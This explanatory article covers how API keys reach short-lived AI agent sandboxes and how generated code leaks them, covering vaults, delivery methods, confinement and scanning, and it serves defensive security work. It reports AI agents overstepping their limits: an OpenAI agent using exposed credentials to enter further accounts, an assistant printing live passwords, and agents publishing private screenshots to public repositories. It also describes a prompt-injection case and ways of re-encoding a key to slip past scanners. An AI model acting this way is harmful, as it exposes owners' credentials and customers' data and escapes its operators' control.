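# Supplying API keys to short-lived AI tool runs: in-memory vaults, expiring tokens and leaks through generated code

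## Tool runs, keys and generated code

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses each step of a task and ordinary programs carry it out. Many agents work by writing code. To total a spreadsheet or fix a web page, for example, the model writes a short program, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result. Some of these programs must log in to another service using an API key, a string of characters that the service accepts from a program in place of a username and password. API stands for application programming interface, the part of a service built for use by other programs. Getting the key to the program is difficult because the program exists for only a few minutes, the machine it runs on is gone soon after, and nobody has read the code before it starts.

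Suppose a finance team asks an agent every Monday for a summary of the past week's invoices. The agent writes a script that reads the invoices from a billing API and posts a summary to the team's code repository, the shared store where the team keeps its programs and documents. The script needs a billing key to read the invoices and a repository key to post the summary.

### One tool run from start to finish

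A tool run is one execution of code or a command on an agent's behalf, usually in an environment that the operator discards afterwards. *Architecture*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, divides the work among three components. The harness runs the model and keeps the session record, the environment runs the commands, and the customer's application server submits tasks and collects results. The environment is typically a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that limits which files, processes and network addresses a tool run can reach. The sandbox gives the program a small Unix-like computer, whose parts OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* lists as a filesystem, a shell and installed packages.

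On Monday morning the finance team's request reaches the harness, which passes it to the model. The model replies with a tool call containing the name of a tool and the text of a Python script. The harness needs a sandbox to run the script, and providers differ on when to start one. OpenAI prepares its hosted sandboxes before the agent begins. It installs packages and copies in files, then runs any setup commands in order. If a setup command fails, the agent does not start. Anthropic starts a container only when the model calls for one. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering article about its hosted agent service, credits the switch to this approach with cutting the median wait for a session's first output by roughly 60%.

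The script now runs: it requests the invoices, adds them up, posts the summary and prints a line or two. In Anthropic's design, the whole exchange is a single function that takes a name and an input and returns a string. The harness puts that string into the model's context, the text the model reads before its next step. Error messages are returned the same way, so the model can rewrite the script and try again until it works. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* presents this loop as a main use of the tool. If the script prints a key, the key ends up in the context too.

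How soon the sandbox is deleted after a run depends on the product. A Code Interpreter container expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI discards its files and whatever was in its memory. OpenAI's hosted agent sandboxes last longer, since the provider can delete one only after activity and keep-alive signals have stopped for an hour. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, Ubl and Arora (2026) describe a product from their employer, the hosting company Vercel, that starts a new virtual machine for each execution and destroys it afterwards. Where several tool runs share one sandbox, a later run can read files that an earlier one left behind.

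### What an API key is

A program sends its key with every request, commonly in a header, a labelled line that precedes the body of the request. The header is usually written `Authorization: Bearer <key>`. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for that header, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it. As with a banknote, possession is enough, and the sender does not have to prove anything else, such as that it holds a cryptographic key.

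The standard concerns tokens from OAuth, a system for granting one program access to another's data, but ordinary API keys work the same way. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* calls them bearer credentials. It adds that a thief who takes a key tied to a service account can authenticate as that account and access whatever it can access. To the server, a request from the finance team's script looks the same as one from a stranger with a copy of the billing key. Some tokens work only with further proof from the sender, but most API keys do not require it.

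What a thief can do with a stolen key depends on its permissions. Stripe, a payments company, issues two types of key that are a good model for the billing key in the example. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, any person, agent or system with an unrestricted secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. A restricted key's access is set to none, read or write for each type of resource, and Stripe especially recommends restricted keys for AI agents. The billing key in the example is a restricted key that can read all invoices, not just last week's, because the permission applies to invoices as a type.

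The repository key resembles a GitHub personal access token, which replaces a password. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* tells users to treat the token like a password. The owner can limit a newer, "fine-grained" token to chosen repositories and permissions. On GitHub, permission to write always includes permission to read, so anyone who holds a key meant only for posting a summary can also read the rest of that repository's contents.

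### Why each sandbox needs its key again

An application on a permanent server can receive its key once, at installation, and keep it for months. A new sandbox starts from an image, a template of files that the provider copies for each machine, and keeps nothing from the previous sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* warns that reconnecting replacement compute under the same environment ID does not restore the old files. A sandbox can also be replaced during a task. When a container fails in Anthropic's service, the harness reports the failure to the model as an error, and a new container can take over if the model retries.

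The key has to come from outside the image each time a sandbox starts. A key stored in the image would be available to every sandbox, but it would also be in every copy of the image made for any other purpose. OpenAI's guidance rules out putting keys in images, source code or logs.

The outside place is usually a vault, a service that stores secrets encrypted and releases or uses them under a policy. A secret is any value that gives its holder access to something, such as a password or an API key. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a scheme in which the customer registers a credential once and then gives the vault's ID when creating each session. The secret fields are write-only, so the customer can replace a token but not read it back. Anthropic periodically looks up its vault credentials again, so a changed one reaches sessions already under way. At OpenAI, a running sandbox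 keeps the credential it started with, and the customer has to open a new session to use the replacement.

The last step is to get the key from the vault into the script. The simplest way is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program as it starts. The script reads the key by looking up a name such as BILLING_KEY. Some harnesses deliberately restrict this. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes removing every variable with a secret-sounding name from the environment of each command, so that a tool that needs a token can get it only through explicit approval. The invoice script needs both of its keys, so under that rule it cannot do its job until someone approves their release.

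### Why generated code is not an ordinary application

Companies routinely give keys to their own applications, but an agent can also run generated code, which here means a program that the model wrote during the task and that nobody reviewed before it ran. Ubl and Arora would trust the harness like any other backend service, because developers build and release it through a normal process. They call the programs the agent writes "the wildcard". Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, that developers largely fix in advance what traditional software will do, whereas an agent decides its actions from the task and its input. The script an agent writes for this Monday's invoices may therefore differ from last Monday's, partly because the text of the invoices can influence it.

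That allows prompt injection, in which text the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Ubl and Arora give the example of an agent that reads a log file while debugging a fault. A comment among the error messages claims that the billing service has moved and gives a "diagnostic" command to run. The agent writes the script and runs it, which sends the machine's login key and cloud credentials to an outside server. In the invoice task, an attacker would not need access to a log, because any customer or supplier who can fill in an invoice description can put text in front of the model. Filters give only limited protection. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of ten defences against prompt injection that found none of them robust.

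Coding agents can also leak keys by mistake, without an attacker. Docker, which makes container software, describes a common case in its post *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. An agent that has to connect a program to an API opens the project's settings file to find the key's name, which also brings the key itself into the model's context. The key can then end up in a configuration file, a test or a commit to the repository. Docker quotes the security firm GitGuardian, which counted about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025 and found that AI-assisted code leaked them at roughly twice the rate of GitHub as a whole. This suggests but does not prove that AI assistance causes more leaks, since people who code with AI may differ from others in other ways. Kenney and colleagues also caution, about the previous year's count, that a detected secret may never have been live.

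A flawless script can still run someone else's hostile code, because scripts routinely load packages, bundles of code that strangers publish for reuse. A package runs with the same access as the script that loads it. Kim and colleagues list malicious packages among the things attackers plant for agents to pick up. *Skills*, add-ons that give an agent instructions and ready-made scripts, carry the same risk. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes bundled scripts that collect API keys from environment variables, which is harder to detect than reading a credential file because it leaves no trace in the filesystem. The paper also cites a finding by Cisco's AI Defense team that the most popular community skill on one major marketplace was malware that worked as described but also sent out credentials.

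An agent may also go looking for access itself. Lacsina's *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident* reported in July 2026 that an experimental OpenAI agent had used exposed credentials to get into additional online accounts. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, though a warning is not evidence that an agent took a key. Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted that it had taken months to discover or disclose them. For anyone running a sandbox, the July case shows that an agent may use a working key within its reach, whatever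 its task.

### The problem that a vault leaves open

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a secrets manager for long-lived credentials but cautions: "Injecting a stored secret into the environment still exposes it to agent-generated code." The vault's encryption protects the stored copy, but the script has to put the real key into a request header, so it must receive the key in readable form. The encryption doesn't limit what the script does with the key after that.

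An early version of Anthropic's service kept generated code and credentials in the same container. A prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the tokens that way could open new, unrestricted sessions. One remedy is to limit what an exposed key can do. OpenAI does this with the key that its own software needs inside the sandbox. Generated code can read that key, but it only permits connecting environments. Anthropic is warier of relying on limited keys, because that means assuming what a model cannot do with one, and models keep getting better. It instead put the tokens where the sandbox cannot reach them.

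Much of the confusion about these protections comes from running three questions together. They have separate answers.

The program can read the billing key if it is stored in an environment variable. If the sandbox holds only a worthless placeholder, and a credential broker outside it adds the real key to approved requests, printing the variable reveals only the placeholder.

Whether the program can send the secret out depends on the network and on every other route by which data leaves. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes allow all outbound traffic by default, but customers can restrict it to hosts they list. Allowing only the billing API and the repository host would stop a script from posting the billing key to an attacker's server. The script could still write the key into the summary, where anyone with access to the repository could read it.

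Hiding a key from a program does not stop the program from misusing the access the key gives. Ubl and Arora acknowledge that the broker they recommend stops generated code from copying a key but not from making unexpected API calls with it while the sandbox runs. Kenney and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a vault, say that even with their own product, an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation that its credentials allow. The invoice script might fetch every invoice the company has ever issued and post them all to the repository without ever seeing either key.

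## What keeping a secret in memory protects

A stored secret and a secret that a program is using need different protection. A secret is confidential at rest if someone who obtains the disk, a backup or an image cannot read the secret from it. It is confidential in use if nobody else can read it while a program works with it. If the billing key travels to the invoice script entirely through memory, it is confidential at rest, because the only stored copy is the encrypted one in the vault. It is not confidential in use, because the script needs the key in readable form.

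Vault servers have the same limitation. According to *Production hardening*, HashiCorp's guide to running the widely used secrets server Vault, the software encrypts the data it stores and sends but must have sensitive data in memory to function.

### Four ways to deliver a key

Root, the administrator account on a Unix-like system, can normally read the key however it is delivered, because root can inspect the memory of other users' programs. Whoever controls the host, the machine that runs the sandbox, can usually inspect the whole sandbox from outside. Some processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the host can't read it, but the key is still unencrypted for programs inside it. The delivery methods differ in what they expose to ordinary programs, and for how long.

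By default, a script that receives the key in an environment variable passes it on to every program it launches. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed on its own key this way until a change in May 2025, described in OpenAI's *codex rs*. Before that change, a command running inside the Codex sandbox could print the variable OPENAI_API_KEY.

Linux also presents each program's environment as a file under /proc. Deleting the variable after reading it gives little protection, because the file does not reflect later changes, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*. To read another program's file, a program must pass a permission check that compares the two programs' user accounts, according to a draft manual page posted on linuxlists.cc (2020). Programs under the same account normally pass. Many sandboxes run everything under one account, so a background program left over from an earlier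 tool run could read the billing key from the invoice script's environment.

The harness can instead put the key in a file on tmpfs, a filesystem that Linux keeps in memory. The script reads the key from the file and can then delete it. Until the file is deleted, any program running under the same account can also open it. Lecture slides from UT Austin's *Protecting secrets* list it as a common misunderstanding that a temporary file is harmless if only its owner can read it and the script deletes it afterwards. Deleting the file does not remove copies that other programs have already made.

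eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a stricter version of the same idea in the password manager 1Password, which presents a virtual settings file that never exists on disk and asks for approval each time a program opens it. The writer's own setup requires a touch on a hardware key. Manual approval works for a developer at a desk, but the finance team's Monday job would have to wait for someone to approve it.

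A third method uses standard input, the channel through which a program receives typed or piped text. The harness writes the key into the channel and the script reads it once. The harness can also open a separate pipe and let the script inherit its file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open file or channel. Either way, the key never appears in the environment file, and the pipe is empty once the script has read it. To get the key, another program would then have to read the script's memory directly. Linux restricts this more tightly than reading the environment, according to Patchew's *docs,procfs*, a proposed addition to the kernel's documentation.

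Standard input is also safer than the command line, where people often paste keys. HashiCorp recommends it for Vault's own login because the shell may save command-line arguments in its history and other users on the same machine can read them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials*, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers how attackers collect credentials from shell history.

Finally, the script can start without the key and request it from a vault when needed. The key then spends less time in the sandbox, and the vault can log each request. But the script has to identify itself to the vault, usually with a token that is also a bearer credential. That token must reach the script by one of the other methods, and anyone who copies it can use it to request the billing key.

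| Method | Programs the script starts | Other programs under the same account | When the key disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Inherit it by default | Can read it through /proc | When the script and every program that inherited it have ended |
| File on tmpfs | Can open the file | Can open the file | On deletion of the file or shutdown of the sandbox, apart from copies already made |
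| Standard input or inherited descriptor | Find an empty pipe once the script has read the key | Need permission to read the script's memory, or must read the pipe first | When the script ends |
| Call to a vault | Get it only if the script passes it on | Need permission to read the script's memory, or a copy of the vault token | When the script ends, though a valid vault token can fetch it again |

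### How a key in memory reaches the disk

A key that the harness stores in memory may still end up on disk. When memory runs short, the operating system writes some of its contents, which can include files on tmpfs, to a reserved area of the disk called swap. HashiCorp tells Vault's operators to turn swap off or let Vault lock its memory in place, though locking makes a machine with too little memory more likely to run out. If operators choose not to lock the memory, HashiCorp recommends encrypting the swap file. Short scripts in rented sandboxes rarely include any of these precautions, so the protection depends on how the provider has set up the host.

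A crash can have the same result, because many systems can save a core dump, a copy of a program's memory that helps developers find the fault. HashiCorp warns that anyone who can force Vault to produce a core dump and then read it may obtain Vault's encryption keys, and advises operators to set the core dump size limit to zero. An invoice script that crashes during a request could also leave the billing key in a core dump.

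Some virtual machine snapshots record the machine's memory along with its disk so that it can resume exactly where it stopped, and any key in memory at that moment is saved too. Others record only files. TanStack's *What a Snapshot Stores* describes a portable sandbox snapshot of this second kind, which by default leaves out the `.git` directory and any file whose name begins with `.env`. These exclusions work only if secrets are in the expected places, so a key that the script had written into `summary.json` would still be included in the snapshot.

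Caching a container causes a similar problem. To save time, a provider may keep a container's files after setup and reuse them for later tasks. Suppose a setup command receives the repository key in an environment variable and puts it in the web address that Git, the version-control program, uses to download the repository. Git saves that address, including the key, in its configuration file. The variable disappears when the command ends, but the key remains in the cached container.

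### Codex and the saved shell

Developer tools also save the state of a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, for the user's convenience. In September 2025, OpenAI's *feat: POSIX unification and snapshot sessions* gave Codex a snapshot feature that recorded the user's shell environment in a file and loaded that file before each command. Previously, Codex ran commands without some of the variables and shortcuts that users had defined in their startup files.

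The file also recorded API keys. The finding comes from issue 30971 in Codex's public tracker, opened on 3 July 2026, and issue 32327, opened on 11 July with a proposed patch. As *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* recounts, the code wrote every exported variable to disk in plain text except PWD and OLDPWD, which hold the names of the current and previous directories.

Codex already had a filter that removed variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names before running a command, but the snapshot code did not use it. Codex could therefore withhold BILLING_KEY from a command's environment and still leave the key in a file the command could open. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* recommends tightening the filter and says this stops the agent from using the saved credentials. That seems too optimistic, since the same article points out that the agent can read the snapshot files. Restricting the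 snapshot directory to its owner does not help either, because the agent runs as the owner.

The first report also described a problem for more careful developers who keep their keys in a password manager and have their startup file fetch them into memory. On macOS, Codex ran those startup files to make its snapshot, and fingerprint prompts appeared as the agent started. A developer who approved the prompt could end up with a plain-text copy of a key that had never been in a file before.

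The copy may not last long, since the name of a test in OpenAI's *chore: defensive shell snapshot* indicates that Codex deletes the file, but a backup or file-syncing program could copy it first. In October 2026 OpenAI added masking for commands that Codex runs on a remote machine. According to the commit messages collected in Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026), Codex now replaces credentials in a supported snapshot with placeholders before replaying it, or uses the real credentials and gives a warning if it cannot do so safely. These changes apply to remote execution, whereas the July reports were about snapshots on developers' own machines.

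Session records can also contain keys. According to *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves the contents of files it reads in plain-text logs, and those files can include settings files full of keys. *shg the shell guard* (2026) introduces a small tool that searches for such leftover keys. In its sample output, one GitHub token appears three times in a single saved session, in text that a tool had returned to the agent.

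Even software designed to keep keys away from the agent may store them less securely than its users expect. Docker's sandbox product holds the real key on the host, outside the sandbox, normally in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux machine with no keychain service running, such as a server without a desktop, it automatically stores the key in a file instead, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*, and prints a notice that the key is "protected by file permissions rather than a password". Any program that can read the file can take the key. Unattended agents often run on such servers, where nobody may see the notice.

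### What a vault's threat model leaves out

HashiCorp's *Security model* lays out Vault's threat model, the list of attacks its designers set out to resist. Vault's protection of stored data is strong. It encrypts everything before sending it to storage, using a method that also detects tampering. The server starts "sealed", without the key it needs to read its own storage. To unseal it, operators combine shares of a root key. By default, any three of the five shares are enough, so no single person has to hold the whole key.

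Someone who steals only the storage therefore gets encrypted data. HashiCorp's *When levee breaks* reports that attackers have taken Vault's storage in past breaches and that the encryption withstood attempts to break it. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but standard encryption should hold against a thief who does not have the key.

Once operators unseal the Vault server, it holds in memory what it needs to decrypt its storage. HashiCorp's threat model excludes attackers who can inspect a running Vault's memory or run code on its host machine. It also excludes an attacker with full control of the storage, who could delete everything or restore an old version. EdgeX Foundry, an open-source framework, has its own secret store, and its *Threat Model* similarly assumes that no unauthorised person has administrator rights, because an administrator can bypass all the access controls.

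For generated code, the most important threat that Vault does not cover is a compromised client. A client is any program that requests secrets from Vault, such as an invoice script, and an attacker who compromises one and takes its Vault token can do whatever that client could do. Vault will check the script's token, refuse requests that no policy allows and log the rest, but it cannot control what happens to the billing key after releasing it.

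The exclusions are reasonable for a storage service, because no server can hide a secret from someone who controls the machine it runs on. Defects in the server are a separate risk, and researchers at the security company Cyata found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities in Vault. Encryption at rest does not protect a secret if a flaw lets an attacker make the running server decrypt it.

### An app that takes the key and disappears

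*IACT* (Lu, 2025), a white paper on an agent system called kragent.ai, proposes a way to use a key without storing it. For a one-off task, the agent builds a temporary web app. The user types the key into the app, which holds it in memory, does the job and wipes the key when it shuts down. The model directs the work but never has the key in its context. For services that the system uses regularly, Lu would instead put the key in the environment of a separate tool process.

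With the temporary app, the user never types the key into the chat, so the key cannot enter the conversation that way. But the agent writes the app, so the program that receives the key is generated code. If a prompt injection has influenced the agent, the app could save the key or send it elsewhere while showing the user an ordinary login form. Lu also gives agents root privileges inside their container. If the app runs there, other code that the agent runs in the container may be able to read the app's memory. The white paper's two case studies, an image-generation service and a set of lecture transcripts, do not test the proposal. Using the app for the invoice task would also require someone to type in the billing key every Monday.

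### Keys scattered across a healthcare fleet

A key that a program receives in memory often comes from a file on the same machine. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company, each on its own virtual machine. The auditor, another AI agent, searched shell startup files, command history, configuration files and working directories for exposed secrets.

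The audit of 11 March 2026 produced four high-severity findings. One agent's `.bashrc`, a file of commands the shell runs when it starts, contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's AI service. Every user on the machine could read the same agent's main configuration file, which held all its stored credentials. A second agent's configuration file had the same fault, and a third agent had an Amazon key in its `.bashrc`. The audit also found loose `.env` files, which hold settings and often keys, on two machines. The other six machines had no findings above low severity.

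A program started from one of those shells would have received its keys in memory as environment variables, just as if they had come from a vault, but the plain-text originals would have stayed on the disk. The company tightened file permissions in a new machine image in February, yet the March audit still found credentials that any user could read. Maiti treats this kind of drift between machines as a separate threat. Nine machines at one company are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show how keys pile up when each agent needs access to several services.

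The company fixed all four serious findings the same day. It removed the keys from the startup files but saved backups, which still contain the keys if they preserve the original files. Replacing the keys would make any old copies useless. When Maiti's paper appeared, the `.env` findings were still open, and the company was moving to a design in which the agents' containers hold no keys.

### The billing key in memory only

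Suppose the finance team avoids all of these routes. The vault releases the billing key to the harness, which passes it to the invoice script through a pipe. Swap and core dumps are off, and nothing saves the sandbox's memory or the state of its shell.

An attacker who obtains the sandbox's disk, the provider's backups of that disk, or the sandbox's image will not find the key. Keeping the key out of the image matters because container images consist of layers, and a file deleted in a later layer can still be recovered from an earlier one. A later script cannot pick up the key from leftover files, even if it runs in the same sandbox. The vault's own disk does hold an encrypted copy.

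Keeping the key in memory does not protect it from anyone who can read the sandbox's memory while the script runs. That includes the host's administrators and, depending on the sandbox's settings, other programs under the same account. It also does not protect the key from a malicious package that the script has loaded or, above all, from the script itself, which can do anything with the key that the sandbox permits. If the script writes the key to a log file, anyone who steals the disk or reads a backup can still get it.

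## How a program leaks a secret it holds

The invoice script can leak the billing key even if it is allowed to do very little. This follows from three premises. A program that puts a secret into a request can read the secret. It can rewrite anything it can read in another form, such as backwards or split into pieces. Any output that someone else can observe can carry the rewritten secret. If these premises hold, a sandbox that contains a readable secret and has any output could leak it, however carefully the vault protected the key beforehand.

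Most scripts use their keys as intended, and a leaked key does harm only if it reaches someone who would misuse it. But nobody reads the script before it runs, so the finance team cannot know in advance whether this week's script is safe.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing that data to the program's owner. In the invoice task, the finance team is the customer and the generated script is the program. An attacker who has influenced the script through an invoice description is in much the same position as the program's owner.

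A leak generally leaves no sign, unlike wrong results, which the customer can see. A script could send the finance team a correct summary every Monday while also leaking the billing key.

Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak a secret into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. Storage means files and other records that the program writes and an outsider reads, then or later. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for running the program, which can contain a coded message and which the owner has to see. A covert channel is one that was never meant to carry information. A program might switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine could detect the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

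The invoice script can use all of these. It can leave the key in a file for a later tool run, hide it in the summary, or signal through the exact second at which it posts the summary. Random delays do not close a timing channel. Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding can get a message through reliably however small the program's effect on the system, as long as it is not zero.

The time needed to send the message varies widely, and it can be long. A key made of 32 random letters and digits contains about 190 bits of information. If an outsider can see only whether each run succeeded, the script can send one bit per run. At one run a week, leaking the key would take more than three and a half years, although a model that keeps retrying a failed script could send many bits in one session. A list of customers can leak the key much faster. If the summary lists 46 customers in an order the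 script sets, there are more possible orders than possible keys, so a single summary that looks normal can carry the whole key.

### Scanning the output for keys

A script holds the real key unless it gets a placeholder instead. Operators who give it the real key often have another program search the script's output for anything that looks like a secret, to catch the key before it leaks.

Scanners can recognise many keys, such as GitHub's tokens and Amazon's access keys, by the fixed letters at the start. However, they can only find patterns that somebody has added. GitHub blocks many known types of key when a developer tries to upload them, but GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a lag before such protection covers new AI companies. The firm found 113,000 leaked keys for one of them, DeepSeek, in public code from 2025. A harness can detect its own secrets more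 reliably because it has the exact billing key and can search for that string, whatever its format.

Neither search finds a key that the script has re-encoded. Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain letters and digits, changes every recognisable part of a key, and anyone can decode it instantly. A scanner could decode Base64 before searching, but the script could reverse the order of the key's characters before encoding it, or send half the key now and half later. The list of 46 customers contains no part of the key for a scanner to match.

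Scanning the script itself before running it is also hard. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agent add-ons called skills and built a tool that follows credentials through a skill's code to the places where they might leak. The tool loses track of a secret if the code copies it into another variable before sending it. They also found that 76.3% of the affected skills leaked through a combination of written instructions and code, so a scanner that reads only the code would miss most of the problem.

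Scanning is still worth doing because a script that leaks by accident usually prints the key exactly as it received it, and an exact search will find it. Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials from a program's output before the model reads it.

### Closing the network

The third premise fails if the program has no outputs. Lampson considered total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program, and rejected it as "quite impractical". Even a harmless-looking request to the operating system can leak the secret. Isolation would also make the invoice script useless, since it has to reach the billing API and the repository.

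Blocking network access is most practical for tool runs that have little to protect. A script that converts a spreadsheet from one format to another can run without a network, but it normally doesn't need an API key either, because programs use API keys to access services, usually over a network.

A sandbox with no network still returns its output to the model, which may have other tools that run outside the sandbox, such as web search. If the script prints the billing key, the model might include it in a search query or in the next script it writes. Lampson's rule for a similar case was that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. By the same reasoning, an operator who does not trust the model with the key has to control everything the model can do after reading the script's output.

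An operator can usually restrict the program's outputs. Lampson proposed that the customer, not the program, should decide what goes into each channel, and called this masking. The harness could accept only a few figures from the invoice script and write the summary itself, in a fixed format with the customers in alphabetical order. The script then couldn't leak the secret through the order of the customers, but it still could through the figures unless someone checked them against the invoices. Lampson also suggested an easier compromise of accepting some leakage but limiting its rate.

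Lampson thought confinement was possible in principle, but only if the system's builders listed every channel and blocked each one, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all. A sandbox connected to the internet has many more channels than the shared computers of 1973.

### Leaks that nobody intends

Many keys leak simply because a program prints them. Suppose the billing API rejects the script's login. The model sees the error and may rewrite the script to print the whole request, which is a common way to debug. The request includes the header that contains the key, so the harness returns the key to the model in the result.

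Error messages can leak a key even if the program never prints it. Some services accept a key as part of the web address, and many software libraries include the full address in the error message when a request fails. One failed request is then enough to put the key in the model's context. From there it can reach a saved session log, a later script or the agent's final answer.

Agents also print keys that have nothing to do with the task. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reported on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review and instead printed all of the computer's variables, including live passwords. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, argues that limiting an agent's own key restricts only part of what it can access, because it can also use any other key it finds in settings files, logs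 and open sessions. McDaniel recommends containing agents, since instructions in a prompt only guide them. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but the coding assistant's behaviour is consistent with the argument.

### What 17,022 agent skills leaked

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how agent software leaks credentials. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP as of 12 February 2026. A keyword search for signs of credentials ruled out 8,343 of these. Closer analysis of the code and written instructions in the rest left 3,156 candidates.

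The researchers then ran each candidate in its own container, with Claude Code as the agent and fake credentials where a skill would normally find real ones. Every fake credential had a unique marker so the researchers could trace it in network traffic, files or printed output. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in the material it was processing, such as a web page. A skill went on to the next stage if it showed signs of leaking in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the hostile ones.

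That left 1,427 skills for three of the researchers to review by hand. They cleared 907, mostly because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of the skill's function. The remaining 520, or 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 security issues in total. The researchers judged 437 of these skills carelessly written and 83 malicious, and sorted the issues into ten patterns.

| Pattern | Typical form | Issues |
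|---|---|---|
| **Careless skills** | | **1,371** |
| Information exposure | Printing credentials in logs or debugging output | 1,007 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Writing a key directly into the code or instructions | 249 |
| Insecure storage | Passing a key on the command line or in a web address | 110 |
| Artifact leakage | Leaving a key in shell history or a temporary file | 5 |
| **Malicious skills** | | **337** |
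| Remote exploitation | Opening the machine to an attacker's commands | 176 |
| Defence evasion | Disguising hostile code by encoding it | 116 |
| Credential compromise | Stealing keys or tricking the user into giving them | 28 |
| Data exfiltration | Recording keystrokes or sending data to an outside address | 12 |
| Resource hijacking | Using the machine to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Persistence | Keeping access for later | 1 |

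Debug logging accounts for 73.5% of the issues in careless skills, or 59% of all 1,708 issues. Developers add print statements while testing a skill on their own machines and forget to remove them. The output does little harm on a developer's own screen, but agent software captures what a program prints and puts it into the model's context, where someone can retrieve it with a later question or a hostile instruction. One skill for Google's office software printed both the token that gives access to a user's account and the token that renews that access, so anyone who could question the agent could ask it to repeat them.

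The paper reports that 466 of the 520 skills leaked a credential while running normally. That is difficult to reconcile with its own test results, in which 237 skills leaked under attack but showed signs of leaking in at most one of three ordinary runs. The attack runs clearly matter, because an attacker can use prompt injection to request a key already within the model's reach.

Nearly 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials showed signs of AI assistance in their development history. The researchers take this as evidence that coding assistants spread bad habits, but to support that claim they would need to know how many of the other skills were also written with AI. If most skills on the marketplace are, the figure is unremarkable.

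Skills also differ from the generated code in the invoice example because a developer wrote and published them before the agent's task began. The 3.1% rate therefore doesn't estimate how often newly written scripts leak their keys. But these scripts can leak keys by the same route, since their printed output also returns to the model's context.

A leaked key can remain public after developers delete it from their code. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, and the marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills. But credentials that developers had deleted from the original repositories remained in more than 50 forks, which are separate copies made by other people.

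### Secrets in commits

The invoice script posts its summary as a commit, a saved change to the repository, so any key in the summary goes into the repository's history. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of the public commits Claude Code helped to write in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

The monthly figures are more encouraging. The rate for Claude Code reached 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the rate for people working without it. By December it had fallen to 13, and the two rates were effectively the same. The fall followed the release of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in late September, and GitGuardian suggests that either the models or the tools around them had improved. For much of the year, commits made with Claude Code were also about twice as long as those made without it, which gave each one more room for a mistake, but that difference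 had disappeared by the end of the year.

The yearly average of 3.2% is inconsistent with the monthly figures, because an average cannot exceed the highest month, which was 3.1%. The average should be well below 3.1%, since Claude Code's commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, when the rate was low. The December figure is probably the better guide to recent tools, though it is now a year old.

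GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, since developers still control what they accept and upload. The finance team lacks that safeguard because its script uses the repository key to post the summary directly, and nobody looks at the commit first.

A private repository limits who can see a leaked key, but it may also make people less careful. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it examined, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Leaked keys also tend to keep working. Of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in 2022, 64% were still valid in January 2026.

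Keys can also enter a repository through files that an agent's own software creates. Claude Code lets a user approve an action once and not be asked again, and it saves the approval in a local settings file. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in places such as shared settings, chat transcripts and older versions of files. A developer who checks only the code would miss all of them.

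Images are even harder to check. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* described more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had published on GitHub, from developers at over 300 organisations. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked their agents to include before-and-after screenshots with proposed changes. GitHub's command-line program could not attach images, so the agents created new public repositories for the screenshots and linked to them from the private discussion. Some of the images showed customers' billing records.

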